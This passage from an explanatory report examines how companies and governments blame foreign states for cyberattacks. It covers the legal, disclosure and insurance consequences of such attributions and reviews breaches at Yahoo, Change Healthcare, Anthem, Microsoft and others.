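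The finding about press coverage suggests that naming a state could cost a company money by attracting wider coverage. CNN might report that China hacked an insurer, for example, when only the trade press would have reported that the insurer lost customer records. The finding doesn't establish this, because major outlets also tend to choose the worst breaches, which would have hurt the share price anyway.

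### Alarm, retaliation and a longer story

At the RSAC 2026 security conference in San Francisco, Mike Egan, a partner at the law firm Cooley, said that some of his clients had a "misconception" about the benefits of blaming a foreign government. Channel Dive (2026) reports that these clients expect the public to ask how they could possibly have stopped the attack. Egan understood the attraction, but said that customers who had thought it was an ordinary data breach may instead wonder what North Korea will do with their records. The breach then becomes a bigger story and stays in the news longer.

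Egan's objection is compatible with Coombs's theory. Customers may accept that the company was a victim and still be more frightened than before, and they may leave out of fear without blaming anybody. Fear may also make people more sensitive to other bad news about the breach. Binghamton University reports that researchers advise companies to take particular care when telling fearful customers how many people a breach affected, because these customers react strongly to the number.

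Brett Callow, who advises victims of cyberattacks at FTI Consulting, warned the same audience that an accused criminal gang can leak the stolen data and an accused foreign government can retaliate diplomatically. Either way, the company may lose control of the story. Megan Stifel, a former White House and Justice Department official now at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, also considered it risky to rush. Egan added that a listed company may have to correct an early statement publicly if it turns out to be wrong. Naming a foreign government can also put an insurance payment at risk.

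The panel's warnings rest on experience rather than measurement, and advisers mostly see clients who are already in trouble. The panelists also disagreed. Egan thought a company should usually keep quiet if the press names the attacker first, whereas Callow thought "no comment" merely lets somebody else fill the gap. But Egan's remark is good evidence that some executives believe naming a foreign state will protect them, and that belief gives them a motive to do it whether or not it is true. The studies above provide some evidence about how often such a claim will work, but much less about how often managers will be tempted to make it.

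### Officials and familiar enemies

Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Voters give a mayor little credit for keeping the payroll system running for ten years, but they may vote her out after one missed payday. Weaver's list of ways to avoid blame includes passing a difficult decision to somebody else and finding a scapegoat.

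Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2010) divides blame into two beliefs: that somebody could have avoided the harm, and that a particular person or body was responsible for it. Naming a foreign attacker can weaken both by making the loss look unavoidable and moving responsibility abroad. Hood also distinguishes three ways officials avoid blame: they try to change how people see an event, arrange in advance for someone else to be in charge, or choose policies and procedures that will be easy to defend later. Blaming foreign hackers is mainly the first, so a mayor can do it after the payroll system has crashed, when it is too late to hand the system to a contractor.

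A foreign government is also a more convenient culprit than a contractor, which can publish the emails in which it warned the city about the system. A foreign government usually has no such emails, and many listeners will disbelieve its denial whether or not it is true. But voters expect their government, unlike an insurance company, to protect them from foreign states. A national government that blames a foreign intelligence service may therefore be accused of poor defence instead of poor maintenance. A city or water district runs less of this risk because it can say that dealing with foreign states is the national government's job.

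Some governments find it useful to blame foreigners. Rozenas and Stukal, in *How Autocrats Manipulate Economic News* (2019), studied daily reports on Russia's largest state television network and found that it reported bad economic news but systematically blamed it on external factors, while crediting domestic politicians with the good news. Bad economic news would be hard to hide because viewers see their own wages and shop prices, but its causes are much harder for them to check. The cause of a cyberattack is also hard to check, since outsiders rarely see the logs. The study does not show how much viewers believed the network's explanations.

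Schulzke (2018), in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty*, applies a similar argument to hacking. Immediately after an attack, citizens often cannot tell who was responsible, or even whether an attack took place. They therefore rely on explanations from a few political leaders and other prominent people, and they tend to blame a familiar enemy. In the United States, an official who blames Russia or Iran will need less evidence to be believed than one who blames a country nobody has thought about. Schulzke warns that, in the longer term, people may turn to conspiracy theories and become less able to hold their own government to account.

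Schulzke explains why a false claim about a foreign state might spread, and the Illinois water pump case, which reporters quickly linked to Russia, fits that explanation fairly well. But a voter who believes that Russian hackers broke into the city's computers can still blame the mayor for not paying for better ones, just as the readers who condemned Tom Smith still held Acme responsible.

Some evidence also suggests that politicians overrate the benefits of avoiding blame. In the survey experiments in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought them better leaders. The experiments covered crises in general, and the public might find a foreign intelligence service a more acceptable target than the usual ones. A mayor can also name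 the foreign government and take responsibility for the city's defences in the same speech, much as the companies in Antonetti and Baghi's studies claimed to be victims while apologising to their customers.

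## How naming a foreign state changes liability, disclosure duties and insurance

After a breach, customers may sue the company, regulators may penalise it, and its insurer may refuse to pay for the damage. Naming a foreign state can help the company in court, though usually not if the company neglected basic safeguards. It can also give the insurer a reason to refuse payment. Most of the court cases so far are American.

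### Negligence

Customers who sue over a breach often claim negligence. They have to show that the company owed them a duty to protect their data, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the theft, and that the theft harmed them.

A company's duty to protect personal information, if it has one, exists before any attack, so the attacker's identity hardly matters to it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), plaintiffs try to establish this duty by pointing to the company's decision to collect and store their information. They also cite laws such as the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and HIPAA, which protects medical records. Most courts do not treat a violation of either law as negligence in itself, but most let these laws inform the duty.

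Reasonable care also depends on what the company knew beforehand. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an insurer could install a software fix for $50,000, and that without it criminals have a 2% chance of causing a $10 million breach that year. The expected loss is $200,000 (2% of $10 million), so it is careless not to install the fix. This is true even if the intruders turn out to be foreign spies, because the insurer should have installed the fix to keep out criminals.

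Attributing the theft to a state can help the insurer more on causation. The customers have to show that the theft probably would not have happened if the insurer had installed the fix. The insurer can reply that spies with a government's budget would have found another way in, perhaps through a flaw that nobody else knew about. If the jury agrees, it would find that the insurer's carelessness did not cause the loss. But the jury needs evidence of what these particular intruders could do, not just their nationality. The argument is weak if they came in through a flaw that had been public for five months and showed no sign of having a more advanced method.

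A company can also argue that the hackers' crime was an intervening cause, a later event so independent of its own carelessness that the company should not have to pay. The restaurant chain Sonic tried this after thieves stole its customers' card details. In a 2021 ruling quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson, Judge Gwin held that Sonic would have to show that the hackers' acts were independent of its poor security, that those acts were enough by themselves to cause the hack, and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Facts were in dispute on all three points, so he refused to rule for Sonic before trial.

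Foreign spies might meet the requirement that the attackers' acts were enough by themselves if they had tools that would defeat any ordinary defence, but they would not meet the requirement of independence if they used a gap the company had left open. Courts are reluctant to excuse a defendant because of the very danger it was supposed to guard against. A hotel that leaves its locks broken, for example, can't escape liability because it was a burglar who robbed the guest. In 2022 a California federal court rejected a similar argument from the phone company Mint Mobile, at least at the first stage of the case. Inside Class Actions' *California District Court Dissects Data Breach Case Allowing Some Claims to Proceed* (2022) describes how a criminal used a customer's stolen details to take over his phone service and then allegedly stole $466,000 in cryptocurrency.

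A firm will also find it hard to argue that an attack by a state was unforeseeable, because governments and security firms constantly warn about such attacks. Sometimes the person whose data is stolen has warned the firm too. Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident, hired the American law firm Clark Hill to apply for asylum, and hackers with alleged links to the Chinese government stole his file and published it. He sued the firm, saying he had told it to expect such attacks, and in 2020 a federal judge let much of the case go ahead. Naming China would not have helped Clark Hill argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because China's interest in the file was the reason to take extra care with it.

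Blaming a foreign state may work better as a defence when the company disputes that anyone was harmed. In federal court, plaintiffs must show a concrete injury, and customers whose data has leaked often rely on the risk of future identity theft. A criminal gang probably wants to commit fraud with the data, but an intelligence service may only want to know who works where. In 2017 a judge dismissed lawsuits over the theft of federal personnel records partly on this ground. An appeals court reversed the decision two years later, reasoning that spies might also commit identity theft. The law on future harm is still unsettled, and *2024 Year in Review Data Breach Litigation* (2025) describes an apparent split between federal appeals courts that deepened in 2024.

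A company seldom gets a lawsuit dismissed early by pointing to the attacker, even when its argument is good. In 2023 a federal appeals court revived a case that a lower court had dismissed for lack of detail. The judges held that a customer cannot be expected to know a company's private security policies at the outset, and that whether a criminal attack was foreseeable is generally a question for the jury (Orrick, 2023). States can sue too. Nebraska's attorney general is suing Change Healthcare over a 2024 ransomware attack, and the case survived a motion to dismiss (Today's General Counsel, *Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Over Massive Data Breach Will Proceed*, 2025). Once a case survives dismissal, the plaintiffs can demand documents and question engineers, and they may learn about a fix the company failed to apply.

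Lawyers interviewed in *Rise Of Nation-State Hacks Doesn't Give Cos. A Free Pass* (Kochman, 2019), some representing plaintiffs and others representing companies, thought attribution was unlikely to matter if a company's defences were subpar. Blaming a foreign state may still help a company negotiate, since most of these cases settle and a plausible argument about causation can reduce the settlement amount. But the health insurer Anthem paid $115 million to settle customers' claims even though investigators had blamed a foreign government.

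Europe's rules leave less room for this defence. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, that a break-in does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But under the ruling the organisation has to prove that its security was appropriate, and it cannot avoid paying compensation merely because outsiders did the damage. In America the plaintiff normally has to prove that security was inadequate. English law is more favourable to hacked companies in one respect. In 2021 the High Court struck out a negligence claim against the retailer DSG by a customer whose data hackers had taken. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *No liability to data subjects for loss of personal information* cautions that companies remain liable if they fail to meet their statutory duties to protect data. Neither court's reasoning depended on whether the hackers worked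 for a government.

### Why nobody sues the foreign state instead

The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 usually prevents people whose data was stolen by a foreign government from suing that government in American courts. The law has exceptions, but hacking seldom falls under them. One exception covers some injuries that a foreign state causes in the United States. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that it did not cover the claim of an American citizen in Maryland who said that Ethiopia had put spyware on his home computer. The judges held that the exception applies only if the whole wrong takes place in the United States, and that this one had begun abroad.

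The hacked company is therefore often the only defendant that can pay. Knake makes a similar point about criminal hackers, who will probably never appear in an American court and could not return the data or compensate anyone if they did. Immunity also makes an attribution easier to get away with, since the accused government will probably not come to court to dispute it. Customers might dispute it if the company uses it as a defence, but they have little reason to care whether the hacker was China or Russia.

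### What a listed company must tell its shareholders

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but it does not have to name the attacker. A company that chooses to name a foreign state therefore takes on an avoidable risk, because investors may sue if the claim is false and the shares fall when the truth comes out.

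The rule allows a delay if the US Attorney General finds that publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A company that named a foreign state in the hope of getting a delay probably wouldn't get one on that basis alone, because the test under the Justice Department's guidelines is whether disclosing the hack would be dangerous, not whether the hack itself was. The company would also have to make its case to the FBI, which can check the evidence.

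The EU sets even shorter deadlines for some organisations. Under its NIS2 directive, operators of essential services such as power and water must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, indicating, where applicable, whether they suspect a malicious act. A company may therefore have to say whether it suspects an attack well before its engineers can tell, though it does not have to publish this suspicion or name the attacker.

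In October 2024 the SEC penalised four companies for misleading investors about the SolarWinds compromise. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' software and used it to enter customers' networks. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the SEC's announcement that Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. Unisys had described its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions. Avaya told investors that the hackers had read a limited number of emails, but knew they had also accessed at least 145 files.

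The SEC punished these companies for saying too little, not for blaming the wrong country. In Check Point's case, it counted the attacker's likely link to a state as one of two changes to the company's risks. The other was that the intruder had stayed in the network for months without the company monitoring it, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. A company may therefore have an honest legal reason to mention a state. The same reasoning could also apply to overstatements. If the attacker's identity matters to investors, a false claim about it matters too, and even a true claim could mislead them if the filing left out that a fix was missing.

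In its first filing on the attack, in December 2020, SolarWinds said it had been advised that a foreign state was probably responsible but that it had not verified this itself. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the case, including the claims about what SolarWinds had told investors after the attack. The part that survived, which Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) calls "a narrow slice" of the fraud claims, concerned earlier statements about the company's own security.

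The SEC dropped its remaining claims against SolarWinds on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) notes that the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. A company that exaggerates a foreign attacker probably has less to fear from the SEC than it did in 2024, though its shareholders can still sue. SolarWinds paid its shareholders $26 million in an earlier settlement.

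The SEC may also weaken its disclosure rule. In April 2026 five financial trade associations asked it to rescind or narrow the rule, according to Free Writings & Perspectives, a legal blog. Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, from September 2026, lists cybersecurity among the topics a forthcoming SEC disclosure proposal may cover. If companies must disclose less about their breaches, a vague claim that a foreign state was responsible will be harder to check.

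### When the insurer is the one blaming Russia

Insurance gives companies a reason to deny that a state attacked them. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian firm's accounting software to at least 64 countries, eventually infecting more than 40,000 machines at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, most of which refused to pay because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

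The insurers hired the security consultancy Kroll, which concluded with high confidence that the attackers were very likely working for or on behalf of Russia. Merck disputed this. A finding against Russia would have helped the insurers avoid paying Merck's claim.

Merck won its insurance case over the NotPetya attack without a ruling on whether Russia was responsible. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division ruled that the war exclusion required military action. The insurers had argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will, but the judges held that courts must read exclusions narrowly and that the insurer must prove that one applies. They also agreed with the trial judge that it made no difference here whether the attacker was a government or a private actor. About $700 million of cover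 was still in dispute then. The state's Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but the parties reached a confidential settlement first, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich American over a $100 million claim. The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit* reports that Mondelez lost more than 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya. The companies settled in 2022 on undisclosed terms, so there was no ruling on the exclusion in that case either.

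The trial judge in Merck's case pointed out that insurers knew about state cyberattacks and had not changed their wording. In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its members to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks in their dedicated cyber policies. Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, sorts the resulting clauses into seven types. Since July 2024, Lloyd's has barred members from selling dedicated cyber policies without a clause that meets its requirements.

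The three main types treat the same attack very differently. The table applies them to hypothetical attacks by a foreign state in peacetime.

| Attack | Type 1: excludes all state-backed attacks | Type 2: excludes attacks that significantly impair a state | Type 3: as Type 2, but only for losses inside the impaired state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies copy one insurer's customer records | No cover | Cover | Cover |
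| Malware shuts down a country's hospitals and damages a factory there | No cover | No cover | No cover |
| The same malware damages a factory in another country | No cover | No cover | Cover |

Naming a state can therefore be expensive for a company whose insurance policy has the broadest exclusion, but it can be harmless after an ordinary data theft if the exclusion is narrower. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), one of the narrower wordings, excludes attacks with a major effect on a state's essential services or security but makes an exception for "bystanding" computers.

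The insurer normally has to prove that a state was involved, and Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) says it must also connect the state's actions to the loss. Under the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025), the main factor in attributing an attack to a state is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located has blamed that state. Governments can be slow to do this or never do it. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) allows for that by letting the insurer rely on a reasonable inference from other evidence.

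Under the Lloyd's Market Association's revised wording, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025), the insurer and the customer consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have. This may include an official attribution, but the government's view no longer takes priority. The change probably gives more weight to what the customer's own investigators found.

If a company's press release blames a foreign state, its insurer can quote the release against it and ask for the findings behind it. The release does not prove that a state was involved, and an insurer with no other evidence would probably lose. The company may also have to wait for its money. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* describes how insurers may pay the immediate costs of responding to a breach while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim until they have investigated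 further.

Suppose a company has a $30 million policy with the broadest exclusion, and naming a state raises the chance that the insurer will refuse to pay from 5% to 25%. This costs the company $6 million on average (20% of $30 million). If it also faces a $40 million lawsuit, naming the state would have to cut its chance of losing by 15 percentage points to offset that cost, which is a lot to expect from an argument that seldom helps a careless defendant. Calling the attackers "highly sophisticated" instead might win the company some of the same sympathy without suggesting that the exclusion applies. An organisation with no cyber insurance doesn't have this reason to avoid naming a state.

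### Who gets to read the investigators' report

An insurer or a customer who doubts the company's account will want to read its investigators' report. In the United States, two rules can keep that report secret when lawyers have hired the investigators. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation.

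Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in interviews that lawyers often discourage written findings, and they argue that this makes it harder for companies and their insurers to learn from breaches. It can also weaken the war exclusion, because the insurer may not get the evidence it needs. Privilege can help honest companies as well as those that are hiding something. Without it, an honest company might not commission a candid report, for fear that plaintiffs would pick out the most damaging sentence.

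Clark Hill claimed that the report on the theft of Guo's file was privileged because its lawyers had commissioned it to prepare for a lawsuit. In 2021 the judge ordered the firm to hand the report over. He found that the firm would have needed such an investigation whether or not anyone sued, and that it had shared the report with its own IT staff and the FBI. A company that relies on its investigators' findings in court will usually have to show them to the other side. It is less clear whether quoting only the conclusion in a press release has the same effect.

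Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts. Plaintiffs can ask for the server logs, question the engineer who should have installed the fix and hire their own expert to work out how the intruders got in. But this is expensive, and the lawsuit must first reach discovery. If the company settles before then, the public may never see the evidence.

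## Companies that blamed state hackers, and what investigators found

Regulators, prosecutors and congressional committees have examined several large breaches in which a company blamed a foreign state or hinted at one, so outsiders can compare their findings with what the company said at the time. In one of the cases below, the company suspected a state, but the attacker turned out to be a criminal gang. More often, a state was responsible, but the company said little about how it had let the hackers in.

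### Yahoo, 2016

On 22 September 2016, Yahoo announced that someone it believed to be "a state-sponsored actor" had stolen information about at least 500 million user accounts in late 2014. It emailed affected users and posted a web page with 13 questions and answers. Yahoo did not say why it suspected a state, or how the intruders had got in, in its *Notice of Data Breach* or the accompanying texts. It did say that thefts by such actors had become "increasingly common across the technology industry".

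Two months earlier, Yahoo had agreed to sell its main business to Verizon for $4.8 billion, and the sale was not yet complete. Fortune's *Here’s Who Hacked Yahoo, According to One Cybersecurity Firm* (2016), a Reuters story, pointed out that blaming state hackers could help Yahoo limit the damage and complete the sale, because people think they are more capable than criminals.

Some security specialists were suspicious for the same reason. Chase Cunningham of A10 Networks told CIO that if he wanted to cover himself he would say "'nation-state actor' in a heartbeat". He thought criminals were more likely to be responsible, because governments want intellectual property, not Yahoo users' passwords. Other specialists told the magazine that a government might well want to read human rights activists' email, and that Yahoo might be keeping quiet to protect a police investigation.

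On 28 September the security firm InfoArmor disputed Yahoo's claim that state hackers were responsible. After examining a small sample of the accounts, it blamed an Eastern European criminal gang that it called Group E, which it said had sold the data to at least three clients, one of them state-sponsored. NBC News took these findings to mean that the Russian government was behind the theft, while the *Wall Street Journal* took them to mean that it was not. A US government source told Reuters that there was no hard evidence yet on whether a state had sponsored the theft.

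Yahoo turned out to be right to blame state hackers. In March 2017 a federal grand jury indicted four men, including two officers of Russia's FSB. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo*, the officers protected, directed and paid criminal hackers, including Alexsey Belan, whom American grand juries had already indicted twice for other computer crimes. In November and December 2014 Belan copied at least part of Yahoo's user database. He and the officers then forged cookies, the files a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in, and used them to enter at least 6,500 accounts, including those of Russian journalists and of Russian and American officials. An indictment is an accusation, not a verdict, but the Congressional Research Service gives it much more weight than a victim's own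 claim.

Those who suspected criminals were also partly right, because Belan searched users' mail for gift card and credit card numbers and took the contacts from at least 30 million accounts for a spam campaign. In Lin's terms, a criminal was giving the commands and a state was the party behind him. *Why the U.S. Gave Russia Too Much Credit for the Yahoo Hacks* (Roberts, 2017) reports a former prosecutor's complaint that the Justice Department was helping Yahoo avoid accountability. The former prosecutor thought the main story was ordinary criminals profiting from Yahoo's sloppy security, and that talk of global espionage distracted from it.

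InfoArmor was probably describing a different theft. In December 2016 Yahoo disclosed that hackers had also taken data from more than a billion accounts in 2013. CNNMoney's *Hackers are selling Yahoo data on the dark web* (2016) linked this earlier theft to the data InfoArmor had found on sale, and The Washington Times (2016) reported that InfoArmor had come across it while investigating Group E. The FBI considered the two breaches unrelated. Yahoo and InfoArmor may therefore both have been right about the data each had examined.

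Yahoo also had better grounds for its claim than its critics knew. The SEC's *In the Matter of Altaba Inc., f/d/b/a Yahoo! Inc* (2018), a settled order whose findings Yahoo neither admitted nor denied, states that by December 2014 Yahoo's security team knew hackers associated with Russia had copied the data of at least 108 million users. The team also knew that the hackers had entered the email accounts of 26 people chosen for their connections to Russia. This is fairly good evidence of a government's interest, since someone who wants passwords to sell has little reason to single out those 26 people.

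Yahoo misrepresented how long it had known about the breach. In September 2016 it said that "a recent investigation" had confirmed the theft. Seven weeks later it acknowledged in a filing that it had identified a state-sponsored actor in its network in late 2014 (quoted in Hackett, 2016, *Yahoo Knew About the Breach in 2014*). At that time it had notified only the 26 targeted users. During the negotiations with Verizon, it had supplied a list of four minor breaches that omitted this one. The SEC (2018) announced a $35 million penalty for the failure to disclose the breach, but did not object to Yahoo's attribution.

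Verizon took $350 million, or about 7%, off the price even though Yahoo had blamed a state, and nobody can know whether the discount would otherwise have been larger. Yahoo's board was not satisfied with the Russian explanation either. Fox Business' *Yahoo Finds Failures By Senior Executives in Data-Breach Response* reports that a board review found senior executives had failed to "properly comprehend or investigate" the breach. The board withheld the chief executive's cash bonus for 2016, and the company's top lawyer resigned.

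The breach also had an internal cause. In June 2018 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Yahoo's British subsidiary £250,000. Its announcement, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Yahoo! fined £250,000 after systemic failures put customer data at risk* (2018), describes inadequacies that no one found or fixed for a long time. One was that the company had not properly monitored the login details of employees with access to customer data. This probably mattered a good deal, because American prosecutors alleged that the hackers entered the network through employees' accounts.

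The 2014 breach therefore seems to have been a state attack that ordinary precautions would have stopped. This is not certain, because the ICO's deputy commissioner said only that better measures could "potentially" have stopped the theft, and hackers with the FSB's help might have found another way in.

In October 2017, Verizon disclosed that the larger Yahoo breach, in 2013, had affected all 3 billion accounts. The following month, Yahoo's former chief executive, Marissa Mayer, spoke about Russia before a Senate committee in a way that could easily mislead people about that breach. In her opening statement, *Prepared Statement of Marissa Mayer* (2017), she called Yahoo "the victim of criminal state-sponsored attacks" and said that "Russian agents" had stolen its users' data. She added that even the best-defended companies could fall victim to such attacks.

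But the Russian indictment covered only the 2014 theft. Mayer acknowledged in the same statement that Yahoo had never identified the intrusion behind the 2013 theft. When questioned, she said she did not know whether Russians were responsible for it, according to NDTV's *Former Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer Apologises for Data Breaches, Blames Russians*. Someone who heard only her opening statement could have concluded that Russian spies took the data from all 3 billion accounts.

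An unnamed American official had already blamed Russia for the larger breach, from 2013, in December 2016 without giving evidence. CyberScoop's *U.S. official blames Russia for Yahoo hack, security experts blame Yahoo’s negligence* also reports the view of Jeremiah Grossman, the former Yahoo security officer who warned against hasty attribution. He said that breaches happen to everyone, but that only long-term negligence could explain why nobody had noticed the forged cookies for three years. The evidence does not show which of the four situations this breach fits.

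### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It handles about half of the country's medical claims, according to a letter from the Senate HELP Committee (2024). On 21 February 2024 hackers encrypted its systems. The next day its owner, UnitedHealth Group, told the SEC that "a suspected nation-state associated cyber security threat actor" had gained access to them. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-02-22 UNITEDHEALTH GROUP INC Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces the filing. The SEC's rule did not require UnitedHealth to say who it suspected.

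UnitedHealth had reason to expect harsh questions. Pharmacies were struggling to dispense medicines, and some doctors would go weeks without being paid. UnitedHealth had bought Change only in October 2022, after the US government sued to block the deal. In that lawsuit, the government cited an internal audit that rated UnitedHealth's data management "Needs Improvement".

The suspicion that a state was behind the attack lasted a week. On 26 February Reuters reported that the attackers were BlackCat, a ransomware gang, which encrypts victims' files and demands money to unlock them. The gang claimed the attack two days later. On 29 February UnitedHealth said the hackers had identified themselves as BlackCat, which Insurance Journal (2024) reported as confirmation of the Reuters story. On 8 March UnitedHealth amended its SEC filing to blame "cybercrime threat actors" instead, without explaining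 the change. By then it had reportedly paid a ransom of about $22 million.

UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told Congress in May that the gang had used stolen login details on 12 February to enter a remote-work portal for staff (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). The portal had no multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone, so the stolen details were enough. The gang spent nine days moving through the network and copying data before it encrypted anything.

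The company knew the value of multifactor authentication, which the server lacked. In *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*, his written answers to the Senate Finance Committee, Witty confirmed that company policy required it on systems reachable from outside, and explained that the server was an old one from before the acquisition. Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024) recounts that Change's own experts had publicly recommended the safeguard in 2022. Two months before the attack, the FBI and two other federal agencies had warned that BlackCat was encouraging its associates to target health care, and had recommended multifactor authentication as a defence.

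This is the second of the four situations, an attack by somebody other than a state, and it came through a gap that the company's own rules should have closed. It is much less clear whether UnitedHealth meant to mislead anyone. It described state involvement only as "suspected", and it publicly corrected itself within days. BlackCat is based in Russia, so investigators may have found Russian traces and read too much into them. But Witty acknowledged that on 21 February the company did not know where the attackers had entered, so it suggested that a government was involved before it had answered that much easier question.

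Whether the statement was a lie depends on what the investigators had told UnitedHealth's managers by the afternoon of 22 February. Neither the amended filing nor Witty's written testimony in May gave UnitedHealth's reasons for suspecting a state. In October, Senator Wyden, a member of the Finance Committee, was still complaining that Witty had given "vague, unclear information" about the incident (Wyden, 2024). Based on the public evidence, the statement looks careless, but it may have been an honest mistake.

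### Anthem, 2015

In February 2015 the health insurer Anthem disclosed a breach that affected about 78.8 million people. The hackers took Social Security numbers, addresses and income data. Anthem's chief executive told customers that the attack was "very sophisticated", but did not say a foreign government was behind it. The company was facing lawsuits from customers and costs that one estimate put above $100 million.

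The claim that a foreign government was behind the breach came from two consultancies, Alvarez & Marsal and CrowdStrike, which examined the breach for state insurance regulators. The Outline's *Hacked American businesses are using China as a scapegoat* reports that CrowdStrike had "high confidence" that it had identified the hacking group, but the examiners had only "medium confidence" that the group worked for a foreign government, which they did not name.

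Leo Taddeo, a former FBI agent who had moved to the security firm Cryptzone, believed that the group was Chinese and had also stolen more than 21 million records from the US government's personnel office. The hackers in both cases reportedly used a rare tool called Sakula, signed their malware with certificates stolen from the same Korean software company, and set up websites that imitated real ones. Taddeo thought China could combine the insurer's records with other stolen data to identify dissidents and blackmail people in positions of power. Philip Lieberman, who ran another security company, doubted that anyone could reliably attribute the attack to a state, and complained that people confuse hacking by a government with hacking by anybody who lives in its country.

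In 2019 US prosecutors charged two members of a hacking group based in China over the Anthem breach, but they did not allege that the group worked for the Chinese government. The charges therefore added little to the examiners' findings on whether a government was behind the breach.

The examiners found weaknesses in Anthem's defences that hackers could exploit, but judged that the company had taken reasonable measures before the breach. The US Department of Health and Human Services, however, alleged that Anthem had never analysed the risks across the whole company and had not adequately controlled who could reach sensitive records. Anthem paid the department $16 million in 2018 to settle the allegations, without admitting liability.

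The Anthem case could therefore belong to any of the last three situations. In a headline, The Outline accused hacked companies of using China as a scapegoat, which goes further than the evidence about Anthem. Outside examiners, who had no breach of their own to excuse, made the attribution and stated how unsure they were.

### Microsoft, 2023

In July 2023 Microsoft announced that a hacking group based in China, which it called Storm-0558, had read email at about 25 organisations, including government agencies. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. Microsoft sells email and other services to much of the US government, so it risked losing the trust of one of its most important customers.

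Nobody has seriously disputed that the operation was Chinese. But the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up to study major incidents, concluded in an April 2024 report that the intrusion was preventable and resulted from a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft.

The hackers had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a user has logged in. It let them forge confirmations for other people's accounts. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work on business and government accounts too. The Board found that other large cloud companies had safeguards against this kind of attack that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft learned of the intrusion only after the State Department noticed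 something odd in its own records.

Microsoft was more open than Yahoo had been. It disclosed early on that the hackers had used one of its keys, and it named the country. It did worse at explaining how they got the key. In September 2023 it published a theory that the key had leaked into a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It later found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the published theory until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. The Board could not establish how the hackers obtained the key.

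The Microsoft case is the clearest example of a state attack that reasonable precautions would have stopped, even though the hackers were skilled. Storm-0558 exploited a signing key, which few criminals would know how to do, but it could do so only because Microsoft had left an old key in use.

### TalkTalk, Equifax and SonicWall

TalkTalk never named a state in the 2015 statements quoted earlier, and the suspects were mostly teenagers. In October 2016 the ICO fined the company £400,000 for security failings that had let an attacker reach customer data. The case fits the second situation, except that TalkTalk called the attack sophisticated and left customers to guess who was behind it.

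Equifax's 2017 breach affected about 145 million people, according to *Thune Presses Current and Former Leaders of Equifax and Yahoo!* (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2017). The later charges supported Equifax's hint that a state was involved but did not excuse the missing fix, so Equifax belongs with Microsoft in the third situation.

SonicWall sells firewalls, devices that filter the traffic entering a network. In September 2025 it warned customers that intruders had reached copies of their firewall settings in its cloud backup service. It first said the breach affected fewer than 5% of its customers, but later said it affected all of them, which could mean as many as 500,000 organisations, according to TechRadar's *SonicWall blames state hackers for damaging data breach*. After an investigation, SonicWall attributed the breach to "a state-sponsored threat actor" but did not say which state.

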